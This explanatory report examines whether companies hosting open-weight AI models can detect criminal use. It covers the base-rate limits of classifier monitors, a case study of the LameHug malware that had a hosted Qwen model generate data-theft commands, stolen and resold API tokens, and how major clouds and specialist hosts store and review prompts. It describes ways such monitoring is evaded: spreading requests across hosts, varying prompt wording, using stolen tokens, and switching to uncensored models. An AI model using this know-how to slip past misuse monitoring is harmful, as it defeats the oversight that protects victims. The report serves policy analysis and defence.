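# Commercial hosts of open-weight AI models as monitors of misuse

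## How open-weight models are hosted and what a host can see

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model, run it and alter it. A closed model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines that the developer controls or licenses, and customers can use it only through services that run on those machines. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than most users own, so many users pay a company called a host, or inference provider, to run the model for them. The host uses its own or rented machines and usually charges by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word.

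Some of those users write malware, run frauds or generate illegal sexual material. Every prompt they send to a hosted model passes through the host's systems, so the host could analyse its traffic for signs of misuse and suspend the accounts responsible. The information that reaches the host is the first factor in how much misuse this analysis could detect and whether detection would deter people who can use the same model elsewhere.

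### From the user to the machine

Suppose a user asks a writing application to draft a letter to a customer, and the application's developer has chosen DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model. In July 2026, this model processed more tokens than any other on the gateway run by the web company Vercel, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The application adds its own standing instructions and any documents the task needs to the user's request, then sends everything with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The user has no account with any company that handles the request after the application.

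The bundle may go first to a router, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts. Hugging Face, a public repository for open-weight models, ran its own router until November 2026. It now sends language-model requests through a separate company, OpenRouter, as Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*. OpenRouter picks among more than 80 providers using live measurements of each, and the caller needs only a Hugging Face credential.

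Some hosts, such as Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten, specialise in open-weight models, while Amazon and Microsoft offer them alongside closed ones. The host loads the model, feeds in the text and returns the response, often on hardware that another company owns. *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained* (Sean, 2026) distinguishes the seller of inference from the owner of the cluster of graphics processors. Fireworks, for example, rents its processors and sells access to models that run on them, according to *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2023) lists CoreWeave among the cloud companies that supply computing power, and *Inference is Accelerating* (Activant Capital, 2026) reports that more than half of CoreWeave's fleet now serves inference.

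Many requests skip a stage. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2 model on Fireworks and serves it from there, so it needs no router. In other arrangements, two companies share the host's role. Microsoft added Fireworks to its Foundry service in March 2026. According to Activant Capital, Microsoft kept the billing relationship and the interface, and Fireworks supplied the software that runs the models. An investigator with a suspicious prompt from that service would probably have to ask Microsoft who had paid for it.

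Companies further from the user know less about who the user is. The application's operator can see which account sent the request, and the router's operator can see which application it came from. A host behind a router can identify the router, plus whatever identifier the router's operator chooses to forward, and the owner of the machines knows only which tenant is using them. The host still receives the full text of the request, because the model has to process it in readable form, although special hardware can hide it from the host's staff. A host may therefore have a complete record of someone preparing a crime but very little idea who that person is.

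### How large is the market?

The best public usage figures come from OpenRouter. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that it handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, up from 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025. Open-weight models' share of those tokens rose from 31% to 78%, and the number of inference providers on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the total for the previous week in November at 210 trillion tokens, with two DeepSeek models the most used.

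The open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's smaller gateway also rose, from 11% in April to 36% in July, by Vercel's own count, and to 56% in August, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Spending has shifted much less, and closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of it on OpenRouter, because most open-weight models are much cheaper.

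Routers handle only part of the traffic. In August Activant Capital estimated OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at 5–10%. Fireworks announced this autumn that it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day through customers' customised models alone, slightly more than OpenRouter's entire daily volume in late November (Lambert, 2026, *How big is the open model economy today?*). Lambert expects Fireworks's total across all models to be well above 100 trillion a day. But Activant Capital attributes 95% of Fireworks's tokens to customised models, which would put the total nearer 42 trillion. Lambert calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and has seen no split between open and closed models from Amazon or Microsoft.

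Revenue and valuations give a rougher but less ambiguous picture. Fireworks and Together AI have each passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Investors valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July (Dina, 2026, *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*), and by October the company was seeking $30–40 billion. Baseten has raised $3 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, according to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*. The leading specialists can now afford to employ an abuse team, but the same may not be true of the rest of OpenRouter's 131 providers.

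### What a host can observe

A host can look for misuse in metadata, in the content of a single request, and in patterns across many requests or accounts. Each host's policy determines what it records. This section covers the data that passes through a host's systems.

Metadata are the facts about a request other than its text: the account, the payment method, the network address, the model, the time and the number of tokens. A host needs most of them to bill its customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It found that all four record token counts and have some form of account identification and request tracing, and that most keep at least partial records of the region that served a request. The survey did not cover specialist hosts. The paper also assessed how well account identification and tracing would work against adversaries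 of differing skill and role, and judged them adequate in two of the six cases where they applied.

If a dental practice's account usually sends two hundred short requests a day, during office hours, and one night sends forty thousand from network addresses in several countries, somebody has very likely stolen its key. The host can tell this from metadata, without reading the requests. But metadata would not reveal a fraudster who pays with his own card and asks for one letter, because his request has the same length, price and timing as an honest one.

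The content of a request consists of the prompt, any attached files and the model's response. A person or a safety classifier (a model that judges whether a text breaks a policy) could recognise misuse in a prompt that asks for a program to encrypt a hospital's files and display a ransom demand. Neither could tell much about the purpose of a request for a German translation of a polite notice that a supplier's bank details have changed, because honest suppliers and invoice fraudsters both send such notices and the wording may be identical.

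Single requests have become more informative as software agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task, have come to account for most of the traffic. An agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and tool results back to the model at every step, so one request late in a session can show the host most of what the agent has done so far. Agent requests also give a classifier more text to process. In October they averaged 86,200 tokens on OpenRouter, about 25 times the average of roughly 3,500 for requests from people.

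Comparing requests can reveal misuse that no single request would. If one account asks for the notice about changed bank details three thousand times, each time in the name of a different supplier but with the same bank account number, the series is plainly incriminating. But a fraudster could ask for the notice once, leave the supplier's name blank, and fill in the names with ordinary mail-merge software. The host would then see only one innocuous translation. A campaign that needs the model three thousand times could spread its requests over thirty hosts, each of which would see only a fraction of them. A router can spread requests the same way without anyone intending it, though the router's operator would still see the whole series.

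OpenRouter already analyzes usage patterns for market research. It gives each API key a score from 0 to 1 based on seven signals, including the rate of tool calls, the gap between requests and the number of turns per request. A key that scores 0.5 or more counts as an agent, and one below 0.25 as a human. In October the median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agents and 47 seconds for humans, and agents used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 1% for humans. OpenRouter cautions that the labels describe how a key behaves, not who is behind it. A host could compute similar scores for the keys it bills, but they would not separate good users from bad. Agentic keys sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, so constant activity at machine speed, which might once have looked suspicious, is now typical of its traffic.

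Hosts can also see which parts of a model are active during a request, which no outside party can. Many current models activate only some of their internal sub-networks, or "experts", for each token. A host could use a log of the active experts to sort requests into broad classes, such as coding or recall of facts, without storing the text. Ansari found no vendor that offers such logs and rated the technique as two to three years away. Knowing a request's broad class would also give a host little evidence of the user's intent.

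### Why the developer sees none of it

A published model is a set of files, so a host can run a copy of DeepSeek's model on its own machines without contacting DeepSeek, and the prompts go only to the host. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this "loss of visibility" first among the misuse risks of open release: the developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. The admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, which develops open-weight models itself, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. A developer that also sells access to its own model acts as the host for those customers and can see their traffic.

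With a closed model, the developer and the host are usually the same company or work under contract, so the people who trained the model can also investigate its abuse. Open release separates the two roles. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* divides control over an open-weight model among the developer, the repository that distributes the files, the product builder and the user, and leaves decisions about logging to the product builder. That division fits a company that runs the model itself. When the builder buys tokens from a host, however, the host can also see the requests, and the builder may be the person who needs watching. A criminal can write his own application in an afternoon and connect it to the host without going through a router or a third party's product.

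The host is therefore the only party other than the customer that handles every hosted request. Applications and routers can add useful information about users, but a request may not pass through either. The owner of the rented machines sells processor time and has no ordinary business reason to inspect what runs on them. Partnership on AI gives hosting services a safety role, but the moderation it recommends uses complaint forms and documentation checks to review the models on offer, and does not cover what customers type.

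### How often is a flag right?

Being well placed to look is of limited use if most of what the host finds is innocent. Four quantities decide this. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful, and it follows from the other three:

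precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a host receives a million requests, of which one in a thousand is harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Its precision is therefore 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, which means that about eleven of every twelve flagged requests are legitimate. The same monitor's precision rises and falls with the base rate of harmful requests.

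| Base rate | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

These rates are invented, and a host cannot easily learn its own base rate because it can count only the misuse it finds. The volumes, however, are realistic. OpenRouter handled 209 billion requests in the year to November 2026, or about 570 million a day. A false-positive rate of 1% would have produced more than five million wrongful flags a day.

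Hosts also earn little per request to pay for checking. At the prices and request sizes that OpenRouter gives for October and November, an average request from an agent brings in about one cent, so a million bring in about $10,000. If reviewers paid $30 an hour spent one minute on each of the 10,890 flags in the example above, the review would cost about $5,400, over half the revenue. For requests from human users, which are much shorter, review would cost nearly four times the revenue.

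In theory, a second check helps a great deal. If another monitor with the same error rates screens the 10,890 flagged requests, it flags 810 of the harmful ones and about 100 of the rest. Precision rises to 89%, while overall recall falls to 81%. This calculation makes the optimistic assumption that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. A security consultant who tests clients' networks will probably trigger both for the same reason. Patterns across an account are valuable mainly because they can provide a different kind of evidence from the wording of any one prompt.

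### Why compare hosts with banks?

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. They too are private intermediaries that carry an enormous volume of ordinary traffic for paying customers, and the law expects them to pick out the small part that serves crime. A bank sees the payer, recipient, amount and date, but seldom the purpose, and a payment for stolen goods looks much like a payment for furniture. Its customers object to false alarms and surveillance, and the criminals among them can turn to cash or a less careful bank. Writers on AI governance have already proposed that sellers of computing power identify their customers, as banks must. Ansari traces this idea and sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to inference. It would be difficult in practice because such proposals were designed for a few large clients who book long training runs, whereas a host handles a flood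 of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Monitoring each request also intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and a prompt may well reveal more about its author than a bank transfer would. Banks also have an advantage over hosts, because a criminal who gives up his bank account must still find another way to move money, while a user who leaves a host can run the identical model on a rented machine.

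## LameHug: malware that called a hosted open-weight model

In the summer of 2025, officials in Ukraine's executive bodies received emails that seemed to come from a ministry. Each carried a ZIP archive, named "Attachment" in Ukrainian, that contained a program disguised as a document. The program displayed a harmless PDF while it searched the computer for files to steal. Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of the emails on 10 July, according to The Hacker News (2025), and named the program LameHug. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) gave the first public account a week later.

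LameHug is the first malware known to have queried a large language model during a live attack. It used Hugging Face's router to reach Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The attackers sent the emails from a hijacked account and controlled the malware from legitimate machines they had broken into. CERT-UA attributed the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from SSSCIP, CERT-UA's parent agency. CERT-UA gave no reasons, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) also names APT28 without setting out its evidence. It calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL and dates its use against Ukraine to June. MITRE's *LAMEHUG*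 (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, treats LameHug and PROMPTSTEAL as the same program.

### How the program obtained its commands

LameHug carried requests to an AI model in ordinary English, where spyware normally carries the commands themselves. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, recovered two requests from the samples. One was for Windows commands to create a folder and fill it with details of the computer's hardware, running programs and network, and of the organisation's user directory. The other was for commands to copy Office, PDF and text files from the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders into the same folder. Both ended with an instruction to return only commands, because no person was going to read the answer. LameHug sent each request with an access token, ran whatever came back, and uploaded the folder to a server the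 attackers controlled.

Some versions posed as an "uncensored" AI image generator. These also sent an image model a fixed request for a picture of a naked woman and showed the victim the result during the theft.

A competent programmer could have written the commands in a few minutes, so the model added no skill that APT28 lacked. But it helped hide the attack. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that a scan of the file would find no malicious commands, because the model supplied them only once the program was running. He also said that a scan would find no code for sending data out, but this seems to be wrong, because Simonovich's listing includes upload functions. The traffic also looked to a network's defences like ordinary use of an AI service.

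LameHug could not get its commands without the host, which was a disadvantage for the attackers. Every infected computer had to send the attackers' instructions, in readable form, to companies they did not control.

### What Hugging Face and the hosts could have seen

The web addresses in Simonovich's samples show that Hugging Face's router sent the text requests to a host called Hyperbolic and the picture requests to another called Nebius. According to Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing*, the router's customers need no account with the host, so Hyperbolic received the incriminating text but probably could not tell which customer had sent it. Hugging Face could see the access tokens, and only it could connect a request for system commands with a request for a nude picture from the same computer a moment later.

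Simonovich counted about 270 tokens. Nobody has published the number of infected computers, but if there were 500 and each sent both text requests once, they would have made 1,000 requests. That is fewer than four per token, so no account would have stood out by its volume. If the tokens were stolen, a sudden change in account activity might have exposed some of them, but a newly registered account has no earlier activity for comparison.

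Repeated prompts were probably the best clue. Every copy of a given version sent the same wording, and a host can count identical prompts without storing them by computing a short fingerprint of each and recording how many accounts produce it. Hyperbolic's page on Hugging Face gives an undated figure of 138,198 requests a month. The thousand requests in the example would be 0.7% of that, which might well put both prompts among the month's most repeated.

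A list of prompts repeated word for word across accounts would also have included many harmless ones. The quick-start guide in Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* documentation has a sample prompt asking how many Gs there are in "huggingface", which a great many unrelated accounts have presumably sent unchanged. Commercial applications also send some fixed prompts from thousands of customers' machines. Somebody would have had to read the list, but reviewing a few hundred repeated prompts takes far less work than reviewing 1% of all traffic. Small random changes in wording would also defeat exact matching, and the host would then have to compare prompts by meaning.

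LameHug sent its requests from the victims' computers, so the network addresses would have pointed to Ukrainian government offices and not to the attackers. Once Hugging Face recognised the prompts, however, it could have used those addresses to warn the infected networks.

The text of the prompts was suspicious but not conclusive. System administrators inventory computers and back up documents every day, so either prompt alone could have come from one of them. It is more unusual that both prompts used the same folder and demanded an answer that a program could run without anyone reading it. But the copying became theft only when the files were uploaded, and the upload went straight from the victim's computer to the attackers' server, where neither Hugging Face nor Hyperbolic could see it.

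### Who found it

CERT-UA found LameHug because people reported suspicious emails. Google's researchers say they identified it in June, but they didn't publish until November. SSSCIP, Google, Simonovich and MITRE do not credit Hugging Face or Hyperbolic with detecting anything in their accounts, and neither company appears to have made a public statement about the case. Google reported disabling the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that called Google's own closed Gemini model, but it mentioned no similar step by anyone against LameHug, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL.

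Hugging Face may have cancelled the tokens without announcing it after CERT-UA's alert appeared. Hyperbolic and Nebius are missing from the partner list Hugging Face published in 2026, but no evidence connects their absence to LameHug.

Hugging Face and Hyperbolic may have kept few records of the malware's requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance*, the company does not store the prompts or responses it routes, and it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, without user data or tokens. Hugging Face used the same wording in a notice dated 15 September 2025, two months after the discovery. Hyperbolic's *Privacy FAQ* says the company discards inputs as soon as it has processed a request. If these rules already applied in July, even an investigator with the exact prompts could not have searched past traffic for earlier victims.

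A company that promises not to store text can still scan it as it passes through its systems, and it needs some records for billing. Hugging Face shows each customer the past month's usage by model and provider, so it could probably have listed the accounts that had used this Qwen model on Hyperbolic and then monitored them.

### Whose accounts were they?

Google's researchers think that the tokens were probably stolen. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, is less sure. She cites a Splunk analysis that reported no embedded credentials, says it is not established whether LameHug carried a token or registered for one, and emphasizes Hugging Face's free tier. Simonovich analyzed the samples and counted the tokens, so the samples most likely did contain them, but it is still not known where they came from. A stolen token would have led Hugging Face to the developer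 who failed to protect it, while a free account would have led to an email address that may have been used only once.

Free access is easy to get. Hugging Face gives each free account $0.10 of inference credit a month, so 270 accounts would have $27 between them, and LameHug's prompts were so short that a few cents would pay for many of them. Fishbein found that most large inference providers have a permanent free tier that people can join with a disposable email address. Only one of the examples she lists requires a phone number. People who need more than the free allowance can pay intermediaries in cryptocurrency, without an identity check, to fund an account at a legitimate provider. The provider's payment records then lead only to the intermediary.

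Resale similarly hides users. A reseller submits its customers' requests through its own accounts, so one account may carry requests from hundreds of people, and one person's requests may be spread over many accounts. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to 64 AI services, and 93% of the projects dated from 2026. About a fifth of the 1,588 routes they traced could choose or rotate among several accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms they could examine, 58 expressly forbid at least one of the practices involved, evidently without much effect. The study covers free access through chatbot websites and similar products but not paid developer access, so it measures a market related to the hosts' own but separate from it. It also counts projects, not users, and many of those users may only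 want free help with their code.

The scale of theft is harder to estimate because each study counts something different. Lasso, a security start-up, found more than 1,600 valid Hugging Face tokens in public code in late 2023, as SecurityWeek reported. This suggests that 270 stolen tokens would not have been hard to obtain. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, counted 221,303 working credentials in public datasets, though these opened services of every kind, including databases and cloud storage. Criminals also take login tokens directly from infected computers. In August 2026, someone released a collection from 5,871 such computers on Telegram. Okta found Anthropic login tokens from 404 of them, or about 7%. Of the 561 tokens, 164 had not yet expired.

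Fishbein and a colleague, however, extracted 647 AI keys from files on VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious files for scanning, and found that about 99.5% no longer worked. She infers that AI companies search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them. Many of the files were old, which would partly explain the result. Still, keys leaked to closely monitored sites seem to stop working quickly, and she ranks private model servers left open to the internet as a more durable source of access.

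Hosts could reduce the abuse of free accounts by verifying their customers' identities, either voluntarily or because a law required it. Verification would do much less against the use of stolen tokens. Even if Hugging Face had checked every account holder's passport in 2025, it would still have traced a stolen token to its owner instead of the thief.

### Stopping a campaign and deterring the next one

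A host can do more to stop malware once somebody else has found it. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LABScon25 Replay*, note that programs of this type usually contain their keys and prompts, so an analyst who obtains one copy can recover both. They searched a year of VirusTotal files and found more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless leaks, as Paganini (2025) reported in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, but this search and another for embedded prompts also found previously unknown malicious tools. A company that receives such a key can cancel it, and every copy of the malware that depends on it stops getting answers. For LameHug, this would have meant cancelling some 270 tokens and blocking two prompts, a modest amount of work that could have protected computers the attackers had already infected.

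APT28 showed little sign of being worried by the prospect. Simonovich observed that the attackers did not try to disguise their use of an AI service, and he took this and the simplicity of the code as evidence of a trial run. They may have expected nobody at the host to look, or they may not have cared. Suspension does little to deter attackers who use stolen accounts, since the owner loses the service and the thief can switch to another token. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, later samples added obfuscation and communicated differently with the attackers' servers. These changes look like a response to antivirus companies and network defenders rather than to Hugging Face.

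A fraudster who pays with his own card has more to lose than a state intelligence service, which is unusually hard to deter, but he also has alternatives. Cisco Talos studied prompt logs that attackers had left behind and found that one of them, after a model refused his request, switched to an uncensored version that complied.

LameHug is also old and simple. Its two fixed prompts are easier to recognise than most later attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' use of generative models as moving to industrial scale by May of that year. A modern agent would send the host far more context about its task, but the wording would change from one victim to the next.

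The case also cannot be used to estimate how often hosts catch such campaigns, because the public hears of an attack when victims report it or analysts publish their findings. If Hugging Face had blocked a similar program on its first day, there might have been no victims, no sample on VirusTotal and no alert from CERT-UA. The company would also have had little commercial reason to announce that Russian spies had used its service.

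## What Amazon, Google and specialist hosts record

Hugging Face and Hyperbolic, which handled LameHug's text prompts, promise not to store what customers send, as do many other specialist hosts of open-weight models. The large cloud companies have more complicated rules. Amazon, for example, keeps the prompts that customers send to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but stores nothing for some other models on the same service. These differences depend much more on whether anyone requires the host to look for misuse than on what its machines can record.

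### Storing, screening and reading

A host can store prompts, screen them with software, or let its staff read them. Staff can generally read only prompts that the host has stored at least briefly, but otherwise a host can do any of these without the others. Customers easily confuse promises not to do these things, because companies tend to market all of them as "zero data retention". Strictly, that term means only that the host does not store prompts or responses after answering a request.

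In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will keep none of their content, except images that may show child sexual abuse, and that its staff cannot read the rest. OpenAI's software still checks every exchange.

Google Cloud may log all prompts and responses from the "Cyber Permissive" version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment, and analyse them automatically. Google employees are not allowed to read the logs of large customers with a negotiated contract. Google says this adheres to zero-retention standards, although the text can be stored for a month.

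A host that screens requests without storing them can block a request for ransomware as it arrives, but it cannot re-examine last week's requests when this week's make them look more suspicious. An OpenAI manager quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A classifier that checks the two conversations separately may well pass both. OpenAI concedes that its existing zero-retention checks have this limit, and it is testing a system, Private Safety Processing, that would check conversations together without showing them to its staff.

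The host could count how often each account triggers the classifier without storing any text. But a count of forty in a week would not show whether the customer is a burglar or a security consultant. The host would then have to suspend the account based only on the classifier's results, ask the customer to explain, or do nothing.

### How Amazon Bedrock decides what to keep

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to its own and other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5 there in June 2026, customers who wanted to use it had to let Amazon pass their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which required 30 days' storage and human review. AWS said Anthropic wanted to detect patterns of misuse that a single exchange would not reveal. With every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS's systems, according to InfoQ's *Claude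 Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Some customers had chosen Bedrock for that reason, and the security analysts at Securosis complained that it had lost its neutrality.

By September the two companies had changed the arrangement. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS* records that customers of Fable 5.1 had to let AWS store and review their content, but did not have to let it share that content with Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention*, as it stood on 23 November 2026, applies the same rule to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Amazon keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and its staff may read any of them, even those that software has not flagged. Bedrock no longer shares content with any model's developer.

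The rule works through a scale of four settings:

- "none": Amazon stores nothing.
- "default": Amazon follows the model's own policy and may store data to prevent abuse, but the developer does not receive it.
- "aws_review": Amazon may store the data, and its staff may read it.
- "provider_data_share": an older setting that once allowed sharing with the developer and now has the same effect as "aws_review".

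Each model has a minimum setting, which determines what Amazon keeps. The customer's own setting only gives permission, and a customer whose setting is below the minimum cannot use the model. Suppose a hospital group sets its whole account to "none" so that Amazon can never store patient data. Its requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier closed model, go through, and Amazon stores nothing, but a request to Fable 5.2 returns an error. If the group then permits review for one research project, Amazon keeps that project's Fable traffic for up to 30 days but still stores nothing from its Opus traffic.

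Customers can also misunderstand what happens when they instruct Amazon in a request not to store the conversation. With some models, Amazon may still keep a copy for safety review, in which case the instruction only stops the customer from retrieving the conversation.

A few customers can avoid the Fable rule. AWS (2026) says the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme will let eligible companies use these models while keeping the data in a cloud environment they control. HKU SPACE reports that, in the meantime, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and 5.1 internally with zero data retention until 31 December 2026.

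Open-weight models go through the same system, but nobody outside Amazon can set a high minimum for them. OpenAI has published the parameters of its gpt-oss models, so it cannot threaten to withdraw them from a host that declines to monitor. Amazon could choose to store gpt-oss traffic under the "default" setting. But AWS reviews content only for models whose developer requires human review, so no employee would read that traffic unless OpenAI required it. Amazon must already have the storage, access controls and reviewers that an investigation would need, because it uses them for Fable.

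Anthropic requires review for the models it considers most dangerous if misused. Some closed models, such as Opus 4.8, are not subject to review.

### Google and Microsoft draw the line differently

Google has a similar category, "Advanced AI", for the strongest closed models it sells on behalf of other companies. It includes all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and four families of OpenAI's GPT models. Google Cloud keeps every prompt to these models, and every response, for up to 30 days. Software run by Google and by the model's developer searches these records, and Google's staff may read what it flags. Google screens prompts to most of its own Gemini models and stores only the suspicious ones, for up to 90 days. The Advanced AI rules exempt all other OpenAI models on the platform, which would include gpt-oss.

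Google's handling of open-weight models is less clear. Its security documentation states that prompt logging for partner and open models is off by default, in line with Google Cloud's zero-retention policy. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* likewise mentions abuse logging only for Google's own models and for Advanced AI. However, OpenRouter lists open-weight models on Google's service under Safety Retention, its category for hosts that may store prompts solely to prevent abuse. Google may apply different terms to OpenRouter than to its direct customers, or OpenRouter may be labelling cautiously, since it assumes the worst about any host whose policy it cannot establish.

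Google also treats its customers unequally. It may log suspicious Gemini prompts from those on its standard online terms, but by default it exempts those with a negotiated master agreement. This probably focuses scrutiny on roughly the right customers, because a fraudster with a payment card is more likely to sign up online than to negotiate a contract. But a thief using a key stolen from an exempt company would presumably be exempt as well.

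Microsoft monitors the use of open-weight models that it sells itself. Its AI service, Foundry, offers a group called Azure Direct Models. A May 2026 list from Microsoft includes gpt-oss in that group alongside GPT-5.5, and the group also has models from DeepSeek and Meta. Microsoft filters their prompts and responses in real time and searches for recurring content or behaviour that suggests abuse. If it finds any, it may have other AI models review a sample of the customer's traffic without storing it. Microsoft's staff read stored prompts and responses where necessary, retrieving them by request number from a secured workstation after a manager has approved access.

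Whether Microsoft monitors an open-weight model for abuse may depend on which company supplies it. Microsoft classes open models from Hugging Face or Fireworks AI as "Non-Microsoft Products", along with Anthropic's closed models, and its description of abuse monitoring covers only Azure Direct Models. Microsoft's reviewers may therefore not check a customer's use of a Fireworks version, even though the customer runs it in Foundry, which is Microsoft's own service.

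Large customers can ask Microsoft to stop storing and reading their prompts, but only if they have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Automated review may continue after approval, though Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without people. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. This is a sensible answer to the problem of the forty flags, because an honest security consultant can agree to human review and a refusal gives Microsoft some grounds for suspicion, though an honest law firm might also have to refuse.

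### Specialist hosts

Fireworks AI doesn't store prompts or responses for open models unless the customer opts in. According to its *Zero Data Retention*, the text exists only in temporary memory while the model answers, or for several minutes if the customer uses caching to save money on repeated prompts. Fireworks does log metadata such as token counts. Its Response API, which manages multi-turn conversations, is an exception and stores those conversations for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off.

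Together AI has also moved away from storing prompts and responses by default. In July 2026 it stored them to improve its products, but by 25 November it had turned storage off by default for new organisations. Customers who leave it off cannot use what Together calls passthrough models, which require retained prompts. Together presumably forwards requests for these models to another company.

Skelton (2026), in *We Built a Private-Document AI App to Test Platform Security*, compared six hosts in April. His ranking deserves some caution because he works for DigitalOcean, one of the six, and praised it warmly, but his account of the others' defaults is specific. By default, Baseten and Fireworks did not store prompts, while Together and Nebius did. Nebius used the stored text to make its models answer faster. Neither host stored prompts to catch criminals, but a host that has kept prompts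 for another purpose could search them after a warning if its terms allowed it.

As of 10 November 2026, DigitalOcean stores no inputs or outputs for the open-weight models it runs itself, including those from DeepSeek, but a customer who selects Claude Fable on the same service must accept 30 days' retention for safety reviews. For batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests together, DigitalOcean's rules allow it to keep policy-violating content for up to a year as evidence for law enforcement. Some kind of check must find that content, but DigitalOcean does not describe it.

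OpenRouter stores metadata for every request but keeps prompts and responses only in limited cases, for example if the customer opts in or a check for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) flags them. It also uses a model to sort a small sample of prompts by topic for market research, and it does not link the results to accounts unless the customer has agreed. OpenRouter could have the same model look for fraud in the sample, but without that link it would not know which accounts to suspend.

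At least one host sells access to stripped models (also called abliterated or uncensored), which are open-weight models modified to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Data Handling at abliteration.ai*, updated on 22 January 2026, the company promises not to store prompts or responses by default. It keeps token counts, times, error codes and billing records for as long as the account exists, partly to prevent fraud. The company mentions no screening of its own. Its "Policy Gateway" lets customers set rules for their own applications and saves the decisions but not the text.

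A host that keeps no prompts and offers models that don't refuse requests has honest customers, such as security testers and crime novelists, who find refusals tiresome and some of whom have confidential work to protect. But it also makes things easier for someone planning a fraud, who at an ordinary host would have to get past the model's refusals and risk having the prompts stored. The company could still screen prompts in memory or close suspicious accounts, but this would annoy customers who came to it to avoid refusals.

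The table shows the rules for a customer with no special agreement who uses an open-weight model. "Not stated" means the document named does not cover the point.

| Host | Document and date | Prompts and responses stored | Automated screening | Human review | Needed to open an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, 23 November 2026 | None if the model permits the "none" setting; otherwise depends on the model | Abuse detection exists; method not stated | Only if the developer requires it | AWS account |
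| Google Cloud | Google Cloud, undated | None by default, though OpenRouter lists possible storage to prevent abuse | Not stated for open models | Not stated for open models | Google Cloud account |
| Microsoft Foundry (models sold by Microsoft) | Microsoft, 3 October 2025 | Samples for human review; period not stated | Every request, plus a search for patterns | Microsoft staff, for flagged traffic | Azure subscription; usually no registration form |
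| Fireworks AI | Fireworks AI, undated | None; 30 days for Response API unless switched off | Not stated | Not stated | Card payment in Skelton's test |
| Together AI | Together AI, 25 November 2026 | None for new organisations | Not stated | Not stated | $5 payment in Skelton's test |
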